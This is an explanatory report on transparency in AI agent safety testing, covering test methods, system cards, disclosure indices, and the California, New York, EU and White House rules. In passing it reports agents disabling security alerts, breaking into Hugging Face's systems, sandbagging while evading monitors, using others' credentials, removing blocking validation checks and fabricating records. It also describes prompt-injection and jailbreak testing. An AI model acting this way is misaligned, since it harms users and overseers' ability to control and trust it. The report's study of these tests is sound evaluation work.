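# Transparency in AI agent safety testing: what developers should publish and how outsiders can verify it

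## AI agents, their safety tests and the documents that report them

Transparency in AI agent safety testing means publishing how developers test AI agents for dangerous abilities and behaviour, what the tests found, and enough of the underlying record for outsiders to check the findings. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Most public knowledge about the safety of agents comes from the companies that develop them, which design and run the tests and choose what to report.

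### Agents and their harnesses

Definitions of "agent" differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, identifies agents by four properties rather than a new definition. An agent works with little oversight, pursues a broad goal through several steps, changes things outside the conversation, and handles instructions that leave details open. Agents pose a separate safety problem because they can change things outside the conversation. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly.

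A model has such power only through its harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes this point in the definitions section of its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

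The harness's contribution can be measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which several of the company's models worked in simulated workplace software (email, messaging, sales tools) with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, produced unintended outcomes such as data leaks or unauthorised purchases at a rate of 18.8%. OpenAI then added a written policy to the agent's instructions, which told the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The rate fell to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the same policy lowered the overall rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy's effect depended on the model, so it could not have been predicted from either one alone.

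Permissions and monitoring matter for the same reason. In a post on how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), OpenAI describes an agent working inside the company whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Without permission to change alert settings, it could have made the same mistake harmlessly. Monitoring helps people respond after such a mistake. OpenAI runs a system that monitors its own staff's use of Astra for misbehaviour and pages people who can stop the work.

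### One test, from task to percentage

Anthropic uses the example of an agent that books flights. To test such an agent, the tester first specifies a harness and a checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. The tester then writes a task. For example, a customer might want an earlier flight, and the agent may rebook but must get the customer's agreement before charging a higher fare. The task runs in a simulated environment that imitates the airline's software and has its own database. A second language model can play the customer.

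Because a model's output varies from run to run, the tester repeats each task several times. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of its messages, tool calls and, where kept, the model's reasoning. A grader then scores the run. It may be a few lines of code, another language model with a scoring guide, or a person. A good grader checks more than the agent's closing message, since an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The tester then averages the scores. If there are 20 tasks with five runs each, and the agent charges the customer without asking in four of the 100 runs, the published figure is 4%.

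A reader who sees only the 4% is missing information from nearly every step, including how hard the tasks were, which checkpoint ran and what settings it used. Developers often make the tasks hard on purpose. OpenAI warns repeatedly in the Astra card that its error rates come from cases chosen to provoke failure and do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI also takes its comparison values for older models from later versions of those models, so the values can differ from those it published at launch. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the model's lowest reasoning setting, to match most real use, and its capability evaluations at the highest.

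An average hides how failures are distributed across tasks. The four bad runs might all belong to one task, which would then fail four times out of five, a flaw that anyone could reproduce. Or they might be spread across four tasks, with one failure each. The choice of measure can change the impression even more. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs. Its chance of succeeding in all of three runs is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Both figures correctly describe the same agent, so readers learn very little from either one if the report doesn't name the measure.

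Scoring also loses information, because a grader can be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in a public benchmark by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. In another benchmark, some tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location. Anthropic advises treating a score of zero over many runs as a probable sign of a broken task. In safety tests, perfect scores also deserve suspicion, because a fault can make the agent look safer than it is. For example, if the simulated payment page never loads, the agent never overcharges anyone and its record is perfect.

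A reader with the transcripts could catch most of these problems, but the summary figure does not include them. Developers also make plain mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the evaluation, an error readers could not have detected from the original scores.

### Four kinds of safety test

*Capability tests* measure what an agent can do when it tries, such as whether it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-protected software. Their usefulness depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or more computing time. If testers make little effort, a low score is poor evidence that the model is weak. One remedy is to publish more than a single score, as OpenAI did in its preview card for GPT-5.6, which plots performance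 against the amount of reasoning. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a harder problem. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

*Propensity tests* measure what an agent tends to do unprompted. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a propensity test around the kind of problem those agents had been working on. It took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag outside the assigned target, in the software that ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted locations 55.4% of the time at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult challenges,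 so the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Propensity tests also suffer most from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. OpenAI reports a study in which models that reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the common worry that models behave better when observed. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. On that evidence, a propensity test is a fair way to rank two models but a doubtful way to estimate how often either will misbehave in real use. The problem is also growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

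*Misuse tests* measure how well safeguards hold against a user who wants harmful help. The usual method is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. In one of OpenAI's versions, an automated attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Readers need to know which safeguards were on during a test. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card on the model alone, without the classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful content) that it uses in its products. The results may therefore understate the safety of the whole product, and they don't measure how much the other safeguards add.

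*Prompt injection tests* put hostile instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working for an honest user. The unit of counting makes a large difference to the results. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted attacks, counted per query. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition explains part of the gap between Astra's two results, because a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would compound to about 3% over 15 attempts if they were independent. The rest presumably reflects different attacks and test conditions. An attacker who can plant text on many pages gets many attempts, so the figure over repeated attempts is more useful to a customer.

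### The documents

Researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a short document that accompanies a model and explains its purpose and how to use it responsibly. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises throughout the chain from data to model to product and that documenting the model alone misses it. Today a system card is the document a developer publishes with a release to describe the system's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Developers use these terms loosely. Google still publishes "model cards", and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose.

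Cards have grown long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on the model's ability to help improve AI itself, on safeguards and on threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how). But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that details of how developers reached their results can be scant. Cards also change after publication. The log of the Astra card lists corrections, rewritten passages and new appendices on three dates in its first month, so anyone quoting a card should give the version's date.

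A system card accompanies a model's release, but some risks arise earlier because companies often use models in their own work (internal deployment) before releasing them. OpenAI's recent cards include a section on internal deployment, but a model that is never released may never get a card. Risk reports, which Anthropic publishes, can fill that gap. In these periodic documents, a company argues how large the risks from its models are, including models it uses only internally.

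A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the flight-booking agent, a system card would report the 4% rate of unapproved charges. A risk report would assess how much harm all the company's models together could cause. A safety case would have to show that the 4% rate is tolerable for this airline, perhaps because the harness blocks charges above a fixed sum and customers can reverse the rest. OpenAI plans to make adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for conditions that make another model misbehave, a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

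### Who is involved

The model developer trains the model and usually writes the card, but a different company often builds the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied run on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company that builds on one of these can cite the developer's tests, but it chooses its own tools, permissions, instructions and monitoring, so the developer's figures may not apply to its agent. OpenAI's users get the confirmation policy by default. A builder who left it out of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had more reason to expect the 18.8% rate than the 8.0% one.

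Outside evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test its models or review its safety work. They include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Government institutes do similar work with public money. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, contributed evaluations to OpenAI's Astra card. Regulators enforce any legal duties that exist. Customers, from airlines to individual users, decide whether to let an agent into their systems and what it may access there, usually based only on the published documents.

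### Claim, evidence and verification

OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates it publishes for each kind of misbehaviour are summary evidence for this claim. The tasks, settings, grading rules and transcripts behind those rates would be fuller evidence. Verification is a further step, in which someone other than the developer repeats the test or examines the records and reports a conclusion.

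A developer can supply any of these without the others. OpenAI publishes individual cases of misbehaviour so that others can examine the evidence and the company's interpretation of it, but publication alone verifies neither. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by contrast, explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give a team from METR access close to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded evaluation, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The public can then read a verified conclusion without seeing all the evidence, but has to trust METR's competence and independence.

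Outsiders can do some verification without the developer's help. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for its own public tests of models from many companies and keeps control of the conclusions. Its prompt injection results across 15 different attacks range from a 2.3% chance of compromise for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. An airline choosing a model for its booking agent could use those figures without relying on any developer's claims. However, outsiders can't test a model in internal deployment unless the company gives them access.

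## How much developers publish now

Developers of AI agents generally publish more about what their products can do than about how they tested them for safety. At the end of 2025, only four of 30 prominent agents had public safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The few companies that train the leading models disclose much more than the many companies that build on those models, and OpenAI's newest system cards cover a wider range of agent behaviour. But even detailed reports have left out information that readers need to interpret test scores correctly.

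### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information for each of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, from price and legal entity to sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) and third-party testing. They started with 95 candidates and kept widely used, general-purpose agents that require no programming. Seven of the researchers divided up the fields, each judging the same ones for every agent, and a colleague reviewed each entry. They used only public information up to 31 December 2025 and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts, but only 23% responded, and only four of 30 offered substantive comments.

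The AI Agent Index found agent-specific system cards for four agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Its website adds that 13 of the agents operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", and that developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these. The website's *Further Details* page names them as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, the same four that have system cards.

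Some of the numbers depend on the version. The Index came out in February 2026 and the researchers revised it in May. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the press release for the original version, gives 198 empty fields, whereas the revised paper gives 227. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported 200, presumably by rounding the February figure. The counts of cards, internal results and third-party tests are the same in both versions, but several others moved:

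| | February 2026 | May 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fields, out of 1,350 | 198 | 227 |
| Agents with known security incidents or concerns | 5 | 8 |
| Empty safety fields, browser agents | 64% | 60% |
| Empty safety fields, enterprise agents | 63% | 66% |
| Empty safety fields, chat agents | 43% | 44% |

These figures also can't be compared with the previous edition's to show a trend, because the new edition has different entry criteria and only nine of its 45 fields carried over unchanged. The previous edition covered 67 agents, with data from August 2024 to January 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*.

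In the eight fields on safety and evaluation, 135 of 240 entries (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% in all the other fields together. The overall share of empty entries, about 17%, makes disclosure look better than it is because the 45 fields include facts that no company hides, such as the product's name and website.

An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public, not that the company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and a blank there may mean that nothing has gone wrong. The Index is therefore good evidence of what a customer could find out at the end of 2025, but weak evidence of how carefully any company worked.

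Some of the paper's counts are also uncertain. It lists Claude Code among the four agents with their own cards, but its case study of ChatGPT Agent says that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one. The reason may be that Claude Code's safety results, according to its full entry, are a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, the underlying model. A strict count would give two agents with their own cards. The figures for third-party testing are also unclear, since the paper reports no information for 23 agents and documented testing for three, which leaves four unexplained.

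### Model companies and agent builders

Of the developers in the Index, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most extensively on safety. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The products of Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one field.

Many companies that build agents on other companies' models treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to set up their own agents, is a typical example. It runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot lists certifications such as SOC 2, a standard for how a company protects its customers' data. A security firm called PacketLabs has also tried to break into the product, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results of that test. The certifications may reassure customers that HubSpot stores data properly, but they don't measure how often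 a Breeze agent would send the wrong message to a client.

Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. In line with that criticism, the Index doesn't count tests of a model alone as tests of the agent. Companies had published system cards relevant to seven of the 30 agents, but most of those cards reported tests of the components rather than the whole agent. The Index's strict rule is reasonable, given how much OpenAI's confirmation policy changed GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour without any change to the model.

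Some of the gaps in what developers publish exist because neither the platform nor its customers have all the information needed for a realistic test. A platform such as HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will make of an agent, and those customers can't inspect the model inside it. For seven of the 13 enterprise products in the Index, developers describe guardrails that customers can set up but don't document any sandboxing, so much of the responsibility passes to the customer. In some cases there may be no results to publish because nobody has tested the agent as the customer has set it up.

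That excuse is weaker for a company that controls more of the product. Perplexity makes both the Comet browser and the agent that works in it. Once a user sends a request, the agent carries it out with little opportunity for the user to step in. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of Comet. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and that a crafted link could extract data from services connected to it. A published test of those attacks would have helped people decide whether to give Comet access to their email.

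### Whether disclosure is falling

The main evidence on trends concerns companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 indicators, covering topics from training data and computing power to usage policies and a model's effects after release. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The paper concludes that the progress made in 2024 has reversed.

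The two years are not directly comparable, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and that the researchers made several harder to satisfy. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new, and all four scored below average: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, more than eight points higher.

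Companies also cooperated less. The transparency reports they submitted at the researchers' request in 2024 included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% that year to 30% in 2025, and the researchers had to compile the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which could mean that they are more open or only that they put more work into the exercise.

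Some of the decline is still real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, and the largest losses (37 points for Mistral and 29 for Meta) are hard to explain by stricter criteria alone, because IBM and Writer improved under the same criteria. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the top three scorers. Disclosure probably got worse at several large developers, but the drop from 58 to 40 isn't a reliable measure of how much.

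The total is also a poor guide to safety testing, since 34 of the 100 indicators concern the resources used to build a model. IBM's 95, the highest score in the Index's history, mostly shows that IBM answers questions about its models. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose tests of capabilities and risks but give too little detail about method for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

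### What detailed reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, to assess how three model reports described each such benchmark. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the benchmarks, two of the researchers judged every criterion independently. All three then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object.

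Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight of those. These totals count a criterion if any one report met it, and individual tests did much worse. The best-reported test in the Gemini report at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 at least partly. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk.

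The o3 report shows how much such details can matter. It included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the difference, perhaps because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI wasn't concealing this, since it stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers of the report had no way to know that the equal scores might be misleading.

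Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder format of the test than the model did. Even so, roughly matching or beating experts is a much more serious finding than improving on the previous version.

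Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts.

These findings have limits. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, and the companies had written their reports before it existed. The study covers three reports, one area of risk and one type of test. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Still, the findings show that a company can publish a long and honest report that would lead a careful reader to the wrong conclusion.

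Disclosure scores have a related weakness, because developers earn credit for publishing something regardless of what it shows. Claude Code, for example, has an entry in every safety field. The field for known incidents is filled because attackers used the product in a cyber espionage campaign. The fields for risks evaluated and for internal results contain the same single sentence, which points to the section on misuse in the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but it isn't evidence that Claude Code is safer than a product with blank fields. None of the three research teams reran the developers' tests, so an incorrect result, clearly presented, would have earned the same credit as a correct one.

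### The system cards of late 2026

All of these measurements describe products and reports from 2025, and system cards have changed since. OpenAI describes five groups of alignment tests in its GPT-6.2 cards:

- whether agents get around explicit refusals or attack systems outside their task
- whether models conceal obstacles that stopped them from finishing a task
- whether agents take destructive actions, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions in realistic workplaces
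- whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents
- whether models break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour

Most of these tests concern what an agent does with its tools and permissions. Staufer and colleagues found that few developers report on this kind of behaviour.

The tests still cover a limited range of conditions. OpenAI says it is working on wider coverage of different harnesses, realistic research work and longer interactions. The fixed tests also check for kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knows about.

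OpenAI's adversarial audits can uncover new kinds of misbehaviour. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI has published these as examples and plans to share more results later, but readers can't tell whether such behaviour is common or extremely rare without knowing how many attempts the auditors made. OpenAI also studies its models in real internal work, but warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next.

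David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thinks the company's problems go deeper than its documents. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks. thezvi, who quotes Robinson's essay about his resignation at length, identifies him as the lead writer of the Astra card.

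In those quotations, Robinson criticizes OpenAI's safety culture but does not accuse the company of publishing false results. He writes that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. This is one former employee's account, but he was unusually well placed to give it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who worked there at the same time, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

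A system card can describe every test accurately without showing whether the company has the expertise to act on the results. Robinson also argues that better management alone won't solve the problem. On *The Ezra Klein Show*, he called alignment a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that more capable models behave safely when people aren't watching. If he is right, some of what readers most want to know is missing from the cards because no developer can measure it.

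## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. These laws focus on models and catastrophes, so they leave out most of what a customer would want to know about an agent. They also require little of companies that build agents on other companies' models.

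### Coverage in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law. A developer can therefore use much of the same paperwork in both states.

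Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they can be fined for breaking the disclosure rules.

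Nearly all the safety duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
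- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

An agent that emptied one customer's bank account would fall far below this threshold.

### Documents for the public

A large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", its policy for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it.

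Both states let developers set their own danger thresholds and choose their own tests, but the law binds developers to the rules they write. A company with precise commitments therefore has more ways to violate the law than a company with vague ones.

The other public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer's report doesn't have to cover safety testing. It must give only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

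A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. The law doesn't require third-party evaluators for each model, so a developer could truthfully report that none took part.

A summary can also leave out the harness, the checkpoint, the number of runs and every transcript. The developer of the flight-booking agent that charged customers without asking in 4% of runs could omit that result, because an unapproved charge isn't a catastrophic risk. Most of the workplace tests in OpenAI's recent cards therefore appear to go beyond what either state requires.

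### Internal use and incident reports

Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. The RAISE Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The duty does not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services or to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. New York must restrict access to the summaries it receives and exempts them from its freedom of information law, so the public can't request them.

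Both states also require reports of "critical safety incidents", which are limited to four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

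Under this definition, an agent's escape from a test environment isn't automatically reportable. If agents break into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, the developer's duty to report may depend on whether the agents deceived the developer and how much that deception reveals about the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a case like the attack on Hugging Face is reportable.

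California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, it has 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. A developer doesn't need a complete account by then. It can amend its New York report as it learns more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

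Members of the public can also report incidents to the New York office, but it doesn't have to review their reports. The office will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, in annual reports starting in 2028. Readers can then learn roughly what kinds of incident have occurred, but probably not which company was responsible.

Each state also has another way to get information. New York requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. California protects employees who report safety violations, according to a Senate analysis of SB 53 (California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). Employees may know about problems that the company has never written up.

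### False statements, redactions and fines

Both laws ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The laws also ban large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans aren't limited to the required documents, so they could apply to a blog post or an interview. They exempt statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

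Developers may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They don't have to say whether the removed material would change the report's conclusions. Because the laws require only summaries of risk assessments, developers can also leave out many details without formally redacting them.

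California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only New York's attorney general can seek that state's penalties, and the act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An order to change its practices, or the publicity of a lawsuit, might well matter more than the fine.

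### Audits in Illinois and California

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to hire an auditor, but Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Each year, the auditor could check whether the developer followed its framework between releases, which a report published at launch can't establish. The value of the audits will depend on which records the auditor can see and how much of the result becomes public.

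California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would have the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm.

California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. A developer or customer could use the registry to identify an auditor and find out who is accountable for its work. However, enrolment wouldn't show that the auditor knows how to test an agent, and the registry doesn't by itself require any developer to commission an audit.

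### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Unlike the American laws, it sets no minimum revenue. The provider of such a model must reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests. These duties have applied since August 2025, with a transition period for older models. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

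The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe its evaluations and safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office therefore gets some of the underlying evidence, which neither American state requires developers to publish.

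Signatories must also have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and can't find anyone suitable. Incident deadlines under the code depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving the model
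- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

An attack by agents on another company fits these categories more easily than the American definition of a critical safety incident. But it is less clear that the duty applies if the agents run on an unreleased model.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A European summary may therefore contain little more than an American system card.

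### The White House Accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment and to ensure that they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives the findings and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

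The accord's external audit goes beyond what California and New York require. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Under the accord, audit findings go to the board, but companies don't promise to publish them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. But unless a company publishes the findings, outsiders have to take its word that an audit took place and went well.

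The accord carries no penalty. The companies accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a related June order in which Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. It adds that a federal task force created on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of that date.

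Congress hasn't enacted comparable disclosure duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to a federal testing programme. New York could accept compliance with a future federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict.

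### The duties side by side

The table compares the instruments that set out general disclosure duties or controls for developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; the code binds signatories | Six companies |
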